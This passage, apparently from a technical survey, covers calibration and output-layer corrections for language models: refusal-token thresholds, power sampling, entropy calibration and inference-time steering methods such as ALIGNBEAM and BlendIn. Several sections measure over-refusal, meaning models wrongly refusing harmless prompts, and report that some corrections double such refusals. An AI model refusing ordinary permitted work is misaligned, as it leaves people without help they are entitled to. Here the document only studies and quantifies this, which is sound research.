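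Luo and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence. A right answer earns points according to its rank, and a wrong answer loses the same number. In a batch of five, the least confident answer is worth 0.2 points and the most confident 2.28, so the model learns to state the most confidence in its right answers.

| Training reward | ECE on HotPotQA (points) | Accuracy of the most confident 10%, HotPotQA | Accuracy of the most confident 10%, six other datasets |
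|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57 | 46.0% | 59.1% |
| Right answers only | 56 | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| RLCR | 5 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 24 | 66.0% | 62.0% |

RLCR gave the best calibration, and RLSR best ranked right answers above wrong ones. RLSR is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly needs to decide which answers to pass to a human. But each HotPotQA run took about 62 hours on four high-end processors, while fitting a temperature takes a fraction of a second.

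The medical test is weaker evidence because so few answers passed the threshold. Both methods reached the 75% target on the questions used to choose the threshold. On the 1,273 new questions, 30 of RLSR's 38 answers above the threshold were right (78.9%), compared with 13 of RLCR's 18 (72.2%). Those answers covered only 3.0% and 1.4% of the questions. If one more of RLCR's 18 answers had been right, RLCR would also have exceeded the target.

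Jin and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a temperature fitted to one dataset often doesn't suit another. Their method, CALM, fine-tunes the network while learning a separate temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary. The training raises the entropy of predictions on held-out inputs while keeping the ordinary training loss low. They report good calibration on four models, especially on subjects outside the training data. CALM seems best suited to models known to be overconfident, because raising entropy makes a model less sure even if it wasn't too sure before.

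### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues train a model to start each reply with one of two markers, one for refusals and one for answers, and use these markers to control refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on general chat data and about 10,000 refusals. The training data also included answers to about 1,000 "contrast" prompts, which are harmless but resemble prompts the model should refuse.

If the refusal marker's probability is above a threshold, the software inserts the marker and the model continues from it, usually with a refusal. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without retraining.

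The researchers tested this on 1,000 prompts the model should refuse and 379 contrast prompts. The default in the table is ordinary sampling of the marker.

| Type of prompt | Refused by default | Refused at a threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Incomplete question | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| Question with no definite answer | 85.8% | 88.5% |
| Unsafe request | 99.5% | 100% |
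| Task the model can't perform | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| Contrast prompt (should answer) | 13.3% | 22.8% |

The lower threshold raised correct refusals by 0.5 to 6 points, depending on the type, and wrong refusals by 9.5 points. The F1 score barely changed (0.940 to 0.938).

A second version of the model had a separate refusal marker for each of the five prompt types. Jain and colleagues set a threshold of 10% for only two of the markers, those for prompts that treat the model as a person and for questions with no definite answer. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for the first type and from 85.6% to 93.6% for the second, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Separate markers help because the best threshold can differ between types. The gain may be slightly smaller in practice, since the researchers chose the thresholds using the test prompts. Adding an offset of 4 to the same two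 markers worked almost as well.

The marker doesn't fully determine the reply. In one test of the single-marker model, 29 of 1,048 replies that began with the refusal marker went on to answer, and 46 of 323 that began with the answer marker were refusals. Many of the 29 were reasonable, such as a disclaimer that the model has no opinions followed by a summary of the evidence. In a separate test on questions about dated events, wrong refusals did not fall below about 35% at any threshold. Jain and colleagues attribute this to refusals the model learned from general chat data.

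A temperature of 2 also made the marker's probability better calibrated, but applying it requires moving the threshold too. With two markers, it changes odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 3, so the old 10% threshold is equivalent to a new one of 25%.

### The error trade-off curve

Each threshold has a detection rate, the share of harmful prompts the system refuses, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds gives the error trade-off curve, or ROC curve. The AUROC is the area under this curve.

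In the earlier example with seven prompts, the three harmful ones have refusal scores of 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1, and the four harmless ones have scores of −0.8, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.2.

| Refuse above | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Lowering the refusal threshold means refusing more prompts, in descending order of score, whether or not they are harmful. An offset or a temperature changes the scores but not their order, so it doesn't change the trade-off curve between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Improving that curve requires scores that rank more of the harmful prompts above the harmless ones.

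Training can provide such scores. Jain and colleagues' single-marker model wrongly refused 32.9% of contrast prompts by default when trained without them. The version trained with them wrongly refused only 22.8%, even at the 10% threshold, and correctly refused more prompts in four of the five categories. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced wrong refusals while increasing correct refusals in most categories.

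A different model can also have a better curve of false alarms against misses. Hu compared the general-purpose models with four models built for moderation, leaving out the dataset of moral judgements. One of them, WildGuard 7B, made fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models' average (13% against 33%) and fewer misses (11% against 18%), although its training data overlapped with one of the tests. Another, ShieldGemma 9B, had a 4% false alarm rate but missed 50% of harmful items. Those two figures don't show whether ShieldGemma has a better curve or only a higher threshold for flagging.

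Running the same model several times can also give a better confidence score. Kumar and colleagues asked each causal question with five different prompts and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. For models with at least 31 billion parameters, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for confidence taken from the logits. The difference was not statistically significant across the six datasets. Keeping only the causal links with a confidence of at least 0.8 by this measure raised the share that were right from 25% to 33%, but the models missed more true links and F1 stayed almost the same (0.314 to 0.310).

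### How often a refusal is right

The curve doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are, but the share of refusals that are right does. Suppose a system refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. For 10,000 requests, the results are:

| Harmful share of requests | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
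| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

Prior correction gives the same answer, since dividing the half-harmful test's odds of 19 to 1 by 99 also leaves 16%.

Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can make a moderator look far more precise than it will be in use. On Hu's balanced items, about 83% of Qwen2.5-32B's flags were right. If 1% of the content were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of its flags would be right.

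Prevalence also affects the choice between models. Hu calculates that OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the six general-purpose models when at most 5% of content is harmful. At 2%, with false positives and false negatives weighted equally, OLMo would be wrong on 10.7% of items and Qwen2.5-32B on 18.4%. But a moderator that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 2%. At their default thresholds, both models flag far too much for such traffic, so a fair comparison would use the best threshold for each.

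A system whose refusals are right only 16% of the time may still be worth using. If answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing is better whenever the probability of harm is above 9%. A developer who wants at least half of all refusals to be right when 1% of requests are harmful would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% while still detecting 95% of harmful requests. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also let more harmful requests through unless every refusal it removed was wrong.

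## From single tokens to whole responses

Moving a threshold on a refusal marker changes a single decision. Many other behaviours, such as giving harmful advice or inventing a source, develop over hundreds of tokens. To adjust these, the developer needs to decide how likely each complete response should be, then work out the token probabilities that follow from that.

### A target for complete responses

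Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model gives the complete response y to the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The developer assigns each possible response a weight w(y), higher for more desirable responses, and aims for the distribution

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × w(y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) × w(y) over all responses, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

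Reweighting whole responses has the same form as prior correction, with responses in place of classes. If every refusal has weight e^b and every other response has weight 1, the correction multiplies the odds of refusal by e^b on every prompt and leaves the relative frequency of different refusals unchanged. An offset of b on a single refuse-or-answer decision has the same effect on the odds.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same target. It trains a model to earn a high reward r(y) and penalises it for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[q(y|x)/p(y|x)] over responses drawn from the new model q. Training maximises

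E_q[r(y)] − β × KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over the new model's responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), and call the resulting target q*. The reward can then be written as β × log[Z(x) × q*(y|x)/p(y|x)], which turns the objective into

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is q*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* as updating a prior (the original model) on evidence from the reward. Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring response.

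Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target from approximating it. A correction can fail because the developer chose the wrong weights or because the software doesn't reproduce the weights correctly.

For a behaviour that should never occur, the developer sets the weight to 0 for responses that show it and 1 for the rest. Rejection sampling reproduces this target exactly by drawing complete responses until one does not show the behaviour. If the behaviour is swearing, this takes 1.1 draws on average when 10% of the responses to a prompt contain a swear word, and 100 when 99% do.

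How well rejection works also depends on the checker. The judge described earlier flags 90% of wrongful refusals and 5% of other replies. If the software redraws every flagged reply, the earlier chatbot with an 8% chance of refusing any harmless prompt refuses only 0.9% of the time. The chatbot that almost always refuses the same 8% of prompts still refuses 7.3% of the time, because on those prompts 9.9% of draws are refusals that the judge misses and only about 1% are answers that it accepts.

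### What the target implies for each token

Let s be the text written so far and v a candidate for the next token. Under the target, the probability of writing s and then v is the sum over every possible ending e:

Σ_e p(s) × p(v|s) × p(e|s,v) × w(s,v,e) / Z

(The prompt x is left out to keep the formula short.) The factors p(s) and Z are the same for every candidate, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. This gives the next-token rule

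q(v|s) = p(v|s) × F(s,v) / Σ_u p(u|s) × F(s,u)

where F(s,v), the future weight, is the average weight of the complete responses that the original model would write after s and v.

The rule adds log F(s,v) to the logit of v. This offset changes with the prompt and with every token already written. A token-level correction that ignores the endings leaves out F(s,v), and a fixed offset replaces it with a constant.

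A constant offset works well when one token determines whether the reply is a refusal. The special refusal marker described earlier nearly does this, although about 3% of the replies that began with it were answers and 14% of those that began with the answer marker were refusals. If a developer gives refusals a weight of 1/4, the future weight is 0.27 after the refusal marker and 0.89 after the answer marker. The correct offset between the markers is the logarithm of the ratio of these two weights, about −1.19, while log(1/4) is −1.39. The later tokens also need correcting, to make refusals rarer among replies that begin with the answer marker.

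### Masks and banned openings

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to fit a format, such as valid computer code. At each step, the software masks every token that would make a valid ending impossible, then samples from the remaining tokens. The output is always valid, but the method can produce valid outputs with the wrong probabilities.

Suppose a model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the format requires exactly one 1. The three valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/3.

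| String | Target | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both digits are possible at the first step, so the mask removes neither and the software writes 1 half the time. After a 1, it must write two zeros, an ending the model would produce on its own only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a valid ending after a 0. Multiplying each digit's probability by these future weights gives 1/8 for 1 and 1/4 for 0, or 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling. The mask depends only on whether each future weight is zero.

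The error grows with the length of the string. With 20 digits, masking still produces a string that starts with 1 half the time, although only one in 20 valid strings does. A test that checks only the format would not reveal the problem.

Banning an opening phrase has a different weakness, which is that bad answers can also follow the openings that remain. Suppose a model begins its replies in two ways, equally often. The first opening leads to a bad answer 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so half of all answers are bad. Banning the first opening reduces the share to 20%, and no offset on the opening can reduce it further.

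Banning the first opening also removes the good answers that begin with it. Giving every bad response a weight of 1/4 also brings the share of bad answers to 20%, since it lowers their odds from 1:1 to 1:4, but the model still uses the first opening 32% of the time. The ban changes the model much more for the same result, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the weighting.

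### Sharpening tokens or sharpening responses

A temperature below 1 sharpens each next-token distribution. A temperature of 1/α raises each token's probability to the power α and rescales the results at every step, which is called local normalisation. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete response to the power α, and rescales once over all responses:

q(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′|x)^α

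Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling produces the globally normalised distribution that power sampling targets. They show the difference by comparing the weights the two methods give a candidate token. Power sampling raises the probability of each possible continuation to the power α and then adds up the results, whereas low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α.

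Suppose a model begins with opening A 40% of the time and opening B 60% of the time. A has one ending, while B has ten equally likely ones, so each complete response that begins with B has a probability of 6%. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, so the model begins with A 82% of the time. Sharpening each token's probabilities separately gives weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the model begins with A 31% of the time.

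Power sampling and token-level sharpening can produce almost entirely different responses. If A has a probability of 1% and B has a million equally likely endings, power sampling chooses A 99% of the time and token-level sharpening chooses it 0.01% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that this can happen for any α above 1, even on two-token responses.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact relation between power sampling and low-temperature sampling. Power sampling multiplies each token's low-temperature weight, p(v|s)^α, by the sum of p(e|s,v)^α over all endings e. In the example, this sum is 1 for A and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for B. The two methods agree at the last token of a response because no endings follow it.

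Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the extra factor as an entropy. The logarithm of a token's weight under power sampling is

α × log p(v|s) − (α − 1) × H_α(v)

where H_α(v) is the Rényi entropy of the endings after v, a measure of how widely they spread. For n equally likely endings it is log n. Power sampling therefore penalises a token that leaves many possible endings open, which a low temperature doesn't do.

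Power sampling has the same target distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the model's own log-probability for the response. The exponent is α = 1 + 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. This reward contains no outside information about whether a response is correct.

### Measured gains from power sampling

Power sampling could nevertheless improve reasoning if a model's more probable solutions are more often right. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "2 + 2" either by planning (40%) or by guessing (60%). It is right 95% of the time when it plans and 55% when it guesses, so 71% of its answers are right overall. Low-temperature sampling with α = 4 makes the model guess even more often, and 74% of its answers are right. Power sampling with the same α makes it plan more often than it guesses, and 86% of its answers are right.

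Summing over all possible responses is impossible in practice, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which avoids the sum. The software writes a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' weights, adjusted for how likely the rewriting procedure was to produce each version. The unknown sum cancels in that ratio. The software extends the response in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten rewriting attempts per block. On maths problems, this uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

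Ji and colleagues instead estimate the sum over endings directly. They consider eight candidates at a time and generate eight sample continuations for each. For one model on the MATH500 maths problems, this reduced the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes. The table shows that model's accuracy in percent, with α = 4 for every sharpened method.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
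|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature of 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling by rewriting | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling by lookahead | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on maths and science and beat it on programming, without any training. But the low temperature alone, which needs no extra computation, achieved 68% to 77% of the gain from power sampling by rewriting, so the large theoretical difference between the two methods was modest in practice.

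Zhou and colleagues improved the rewriting method by choosing better positions. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so rewriting there changes details but keeps the same approach. Their method more often picks positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen, which often mark a choice between approaches. Across five models, it beat low-temperature sampling by 2.4 to 10.7 points on MATH500, but by only 0.3 to 2.4 points on GPQA.

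A low temperature can also beat power sampling. In Ji and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 43.0% on GPQA with a low temperature and 36.4% with power sampling. The gap is only 13 questions out of 198, but it shows that power sampling isn't reliably better on every task. Taking the most common of 16 answers, a simple form of voting, also beat both versions of power sampling on MATH500, with a score of 78.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

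Tomihari and Sato prove that as α rises, the average score on a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between a response's score and its log-probability. More sharpening therefore helps only while more probable responses tend to score higher. As a check, they applied power sampling to a model with random weights. Its responses became more probable, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

The same condition applies to safety. If A in the earlier example is a harmful answer that the model always words the same way, and B is a refusal that it words in ten ways, squaring the response probabilities would raise the chance of the harmful answer from 40% to 82%. Real refusals are probably more formulaic than harmful answers, in which case sharpening would favour refusing, but a developer would have to test this.

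Training can remove most of the extra computation at run time. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power samples for 500 maths problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3% with ordinary sampling, and from 68.3% to 72.2% at a low temperature. Power sampling from the original model gave 71.4%. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this is no longer an output-layer fix.

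### Better responses, worse votes

Improving individual responses can make a vote among them worse. Suppose a model can reach the right answer in two ways, each with a probability of 20%, and a particular wrong answer in one way, with a probability of 25%. The other 35% is spread over many rare responses with different wrong answers. The right answer then wins a large vote by 40% to 25%.

Raising the response probabilities to the fourth power almost eliminates the rare responses. The right answer rises to 45%, so a single response is more likely to be correct than before, but the main wrong answer rises to 55% and now wins the vote.

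*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found this pattern in real models. In one setting, the average probability of a correct response rose from 43% to 46%, but the right answer went from leading its strongest rival by an average of 13 points to trailing it by an average of 7.

Researchers tested three models on three benchmarks, drawing eight responses per problem. In seven of the nine combinations, weighting the responses as power sampling would with α = 4 gave worse results than counting them equally. The other two combinations, both on programming, improved. The largest fall was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad-style maths, where using only the first response would have given 21.5%.

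This is stronger evidence against the weighting than against power sampling itself. With α = 4, each of the eight responses gets a weight proportional to the cube of its probability. If the log-probabilities of two long responses differ by 10, their weights differ by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion, so one response can decide the vote. Eight fresh power samples might disagree. In a separate test, weighting the responses from one run of a power sampler gave the same answer as a vote over eight runs on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But those responses came from a power sampler, so the result doesn't show how well weighting works on ordinary responses.

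Yang and colleagues also tried weights that depend on a response's rank within its group of eight and level off near the top. These beat equal weights in five combinations and tied in one, and their largest loss was one point. A developer who combines several responses should test a correction on the combined answer, because better single responses don't guarantee a better vote.

### Uncertainty that grows with length

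Even without correction, long responses can drift away from the text the model learned to imitate. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's log loss with its entropy. The log loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of human text, and the entropy is the same average over text the model generates. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, so that its uncertainty while writing matches its error on human text.

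Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that entropy was higher on a model's own text than on human text in all four models they tested. They report both as perplexities, which can be read as the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own. The entropy rose as the generated text grew longer.

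Good next-word prediction doesn't rule this out. Let ε be the model's average excess loss per word compared with a perfect predictor, M the size of its vocabulary and T the length of the text. After a tiny adjustment that rules out near-zero probabilities, the gap between log loss and entropy is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

With an excess loss of 0.001, a 1,000-word text and a 50,000-word vocabulary, the bound is about 15. But the entropy per word can't exceed log 50,000, or 10.8, so the bound guarantees nothing.

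Braverman and colleagues show that this worst case is possible. A model could imitate human text perfectly, except that before each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This would add only about 0.001 to its loss per word on human text, but about 37% of the words it writes in 1,000-word texts would be random. In training, the model predicts each word from the human text before it, so what it does after its own mistakes hardly affects the loss.

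They also prove that a repair exists, which is to raise the probability of each complete text to whichever power gives the lowest log loss on human text. The adjusted model's entropy then equals its log loss, which is no higher than before. This is temperature scaling applied to whole texts, so it gives the same distribution that power sampling targets, with a fitted exponent. This repair also requires a sum over all possible texts.

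A version that needs less computation looks one word ahead. It lowers the score of each candidate word in proportion to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it, and fits the strength of this penalty on human text. In an LSTM, an older type of network, this reduced the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20. The method guarantees a match only for uncertainty one step ahead, and it has to run the model on every candidate it considers.

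### Larger models and the cost of truncation

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models drift less, using four model families ranging from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens.

Model size made little difference on ordinary text. In the two newer families, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large had a gap about 26% smaller. In the two older families, the gap hardly shrank. It shrank faster on code, with exponents of about −0.35 for the newer families and −0.2 for the older ones. At −0.35, a tenfold increase in size reduces the gap by 55%.

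A simple model suggests why. Suppose text goes wrong whenever a language model writes a token it saw only once in training. More training data makes rare tokens familiar but also brings new ones. If a token's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −a, the chance of writing a token seen only once is proportional to m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For ordinary text, a is about 1, which gives an exponent near zero. For the code, a was 1.5, which gives −0.33. The predictions fit the measurements fairly well, but three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

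Developers usually control the drift by truncation, which means removing unlikely tokens or making them rarer, for example by lowering the temperature. Cao and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised log loss, so the model gave less probability to text people had written. The temperature that closed the gap between entropy and log loss was similar for small and large models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also reduced entropy and raised log loss, and some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. A developer who judges a correction only by how coherent the output looks would miss this loss of variety.

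The trade-off isn't inevitable in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction can close the gap without raising the log loss, if another model can accurately predict how much entropy will follow each candidate token. The score of token v at step t becomes

(1 + a_t) × log p(v|s) − a_t × H(v)

where H(v) is the total entropy of everything the corrected model would write after v, and a_t is a strength fitted on human text. This is almost the same as the rule for power sampling, with α = 1 + a_t and ordinary entropy in place of Rényi entropy. Again, the correction needs to account for what each token leads to.

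The procedure takes a feasible number of steps in theory but is impractical as it stands, because it trains a separate predictor for every position in the response and every token in the vocabulary. A usable version would need a single, fast estimate of how the rest of the response will turn out. Some systems that use a second model to guide the choice of each token learn estimates of this kind.

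## Steering each token with a second model or a learned correction

The right correction for a token depends on the prompt, the text so far and the likely continuation, so a fixed offset can only approximate it. Some methods compute a new correction at every step, using either a second language model or a small network trained for the purpose.

### The general formula

Let s be the text so far and v a candidate for the next token. The corrected logit is

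z′(v) = z(v) + λ(s) × d(v|s)

where d(v|s) is the correction for v and λ(s) is its strength. A fixed offset is the special case in which neither depends on s.

Proxy tuning, a method from 2024, sets d to the difference between the logits of two small models, one aligned (trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests) and one not. Suppose that for a harmful request the aligned model gives "Sorry" odds of 4 to 1 over "Sure", while the unaligned one gives odds of 1 to 4. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the large model's odds of "Sorry" by 16. If the two small models give the same odds for a cake recipe, the correction leaves the large model's odds unchanged, whereas a fixed offset would multiply them by 16 there too.

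Other designs take d from a reward model, which scores text for quality or safety. Most reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for half-finished ones are unreliable. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a reward model to score each next token.

Some systems average the two models' probabilities instead of adding to the logits. If g(v) is the guiding model's probability for v and p(v) is the base model's, the result is

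p′(v) = (1 − α) × p(v) + α × g(v)

Averaging the base model's probabilities p with the guide's probabilities g, with weight α on the guide, has the same effect as adding log[1 − α + α × g(v)/p(v)] to the logit of each token v. That offset can't fall below log(1 − α), so averaging with equal weights can at most halve a token's probability, while adding a correction directly to the logits has no such limit. For example, if the base model gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 1%, and the guide gives "Sure" 0% and "Sorry" 85%, the averages are 45% and 43%, so "Sure" still ranks first.

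### PALC: offsets computed from the internal vector

Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, attach a small network to a language model and leave the model itself unchanged. At each step the network reads the model's last internal vector, h, and produces an offset for every token in the vocabulary:

m = W_up × ReLU(W_down × h)

z′ = z + γ × m

W_down compresses the vector to a few hundred numbers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_up expands the result to the size of the vocabulary. The developer can change the strength γ at run time. The network adds about nine million parameters to a model with seven billion. It learns from pairs of replies by making the one people preferred more probable relative to the other.

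Papernotes' online summary of *PALC* gives results from a test in which GPT-5 compared replies. Counting a tie as half a win, PALC won 58% of comparisons with the unmodified model. It won 41% against direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes the model itself on preference pairs, and 44% against GenARM with a seven-billion-parameter reward model. PALC made generation 8% slower, while GenARM took more than three times as long as the unmodified model.

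PALC's win rate against the unmodified model stayed between 55% and 58% for strengths from 0.5 to 3, but fell to 39% at a strength of 10. Widening the compressed vector from 256 numbers to 4,096 cut the win rate to 18%, which Papernotes attributes to overfitting. These results come from one model and one dataset, so they are weak evidence about other models.

### ALIGNBEAM: an aligned model for the first few tokens

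Fine-tuning a model for a field such as medicine often weakens its safety training. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) try to restore refusals without retraining. Their system, ALIGNBEAM, runs a small aligned model, called the anchor, alongside the specialised one. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, so the anchor is normally used only for the first six. One maths model needed 20, because with six it began to refuse and then answered anyway.

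At each of these steps, the software converts the anchor's 50 most probable tokens into text and then into tokens of the other model's vocabulary, so it can combine models from different families. It averages the two models' probabilities for these tokens and discards all other tokens. By default, it keeps three openings, has the specialised model finish each one without the other model, and returns the reply that an LLM judge rates least harmful.

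Chawla and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a 3-billion-parameter anchor. The average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests in longer scenarios, it rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. These rates count replies that contain phrases such as "I cannot", so they miss some politely worded refusals. When a judge model scored the WildJailbreak replies instead, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 8.6.

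Chawla and colleagues blame the short prefix, because harm can appear after the anchor stops contributing. The anchor may also fail to recognise disguised requests. When they applied ALIGNBEAM to a Llama model that already had safety training, the share of safe replies on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%.

Starting every reply with "I cannot comply with that request because" and letting the model continue is a much simpler fix, and it did about as well on direct requests. The table shows refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a model without safety training.

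| Prompts | No correction | Fixed opening | ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 17.5% | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 15.0% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| Sorry-Bench (harmful) | 10.9% | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 11.0% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| JailbreakBench (harmless) | 10.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% |

The anchor's safety training explains only part of the gain. With an anchor of the same size but no safety training, Llama still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests, achieving two thirds of the improvement. That anchor may have learned to refuse from its general training text, since a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused 91.9% of the same requests on its own.

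ALIGNBEAM also passes on the anchor's needless refusals, which is why refusals of harmless prompts at least doubled in the table. Refusals on XSTest rose even more, from 5.6% to 40.0%, but some of the new ones were right because XSTest also includes harmful prompts. In a separate run, lowering the anchor's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard only from 20.2% to 17.8%, but cut refusals of direct harmful requests from 91% to 38%.

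### Sparse junction steering: acting where the next token is uncertain

A guide can also act throughout the response but only at selected tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, use a value model, which estimates from a partial response how much reward the finished one will earn. For the ten most probable candidates, the rule is

z′(v) = z(v) + β × V(s,v) if the entropy at s is above a threshold

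z′(v) = z(v) otherwise

where V(s,v) is the estimated value after adding v.

The value model has to learn from one reward per complete response. Earlier methods trained it to predict that reward at every token, and its values became nearly constant after the first few tokens. Hu and colleagues require only that the average value over a response match the reward. They checked their model by inserting the words "Banana elephant purple" halfway through responses. In one test, it scored the inserted words 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the response, compared with 1.3 for a model trained the earlier way.

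Better value estimates made a large difference even when Hu and colleagues steered every token. For Qwen3-1.7B, steering with a reward model designed for complete responses raised the safety score from −6.5 to −3.5 but lowered the helpfulness score from 1.8 to −9.6. Steering with their value model raised safety to 16.3 and helpfulness to 5.5.

Entropy was a better basis for choosing which tokens to steer than random selection, position or the model's attention patterns. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on safety but did poorly on helpfulness. The best results usually came from steering 20% to 80% of tokens, and steering more sometimes lowered quality. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 models without chat training matched or beat the official chat versions on most tests. Llama models remained behind their chat versions on helpfulness and honesty.

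The scores in these tests came from a reward model in the same series as the one that supplied the training rewards, so the two may make the same errors. The relative trends were the same when GPT-4o was the judge.

### BlendIn and the intervention rate

Nudging, an earlier method, lets an aligned guide model choose the next token whenever the base model's top probability is below a threshold. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, studied it with a 40% threshold, using nine pairs of models on six benchmarks. They measured the intervention rate, the share of generated tokens at which the guide stepped in. Pairs with higher rates tended to score worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the benchmarks. Performance was generally poor when the rate exceeded about 20%.

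The proposed explanation is that a bad suggestion from the guide leaves the base model with text that is hard to continue, so the base model becomes uncertain again and triggers another suggestion. A high rate of suggestions would then be mostly a symptom of poor guidance. Capping the rate at 15% made results worse for all four model pairs tested on school maths problems. Accuracy fell from 54% to 46% for one pair and from 67% to 58% for another.

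BlendIn, their alternative, averages the two models' probabilities at the uncertain tokens and picks the token with the highest result. The guide's weight is

α = g_max / (p_max + g_max) + 0.1 × p(guide's top token)

where p_max and g_max are the top probabilities of the base model and the guide. Suppose the base model gives its top token 30%, the guide gives a different token 60%, and neither gives the other's choice any probability. Then α is 2/3, and the guide's token wins by 40% to 10%. If the guide were only 25% sure, the base model's token would win by 16% to 11%.

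In this simple case, BlendIn overrides the guide only when the guide is less confident than a base model whose own confidence is below 40%. That may be why its accuracy on full test sets was only 0 to 2 points higher than Nudging's, well within the margins of error. Gan and colleagues also report improvements of up to 50%, but these come from samples of 100 prompts. The 50% was a rise from 10 correct answers to 15 on XSTest. The same pair of models scored 90% on the full XSTest with either method. The gap between the sample and full-test scores is far too large to be due to chance, so the sample result deserves little weight.

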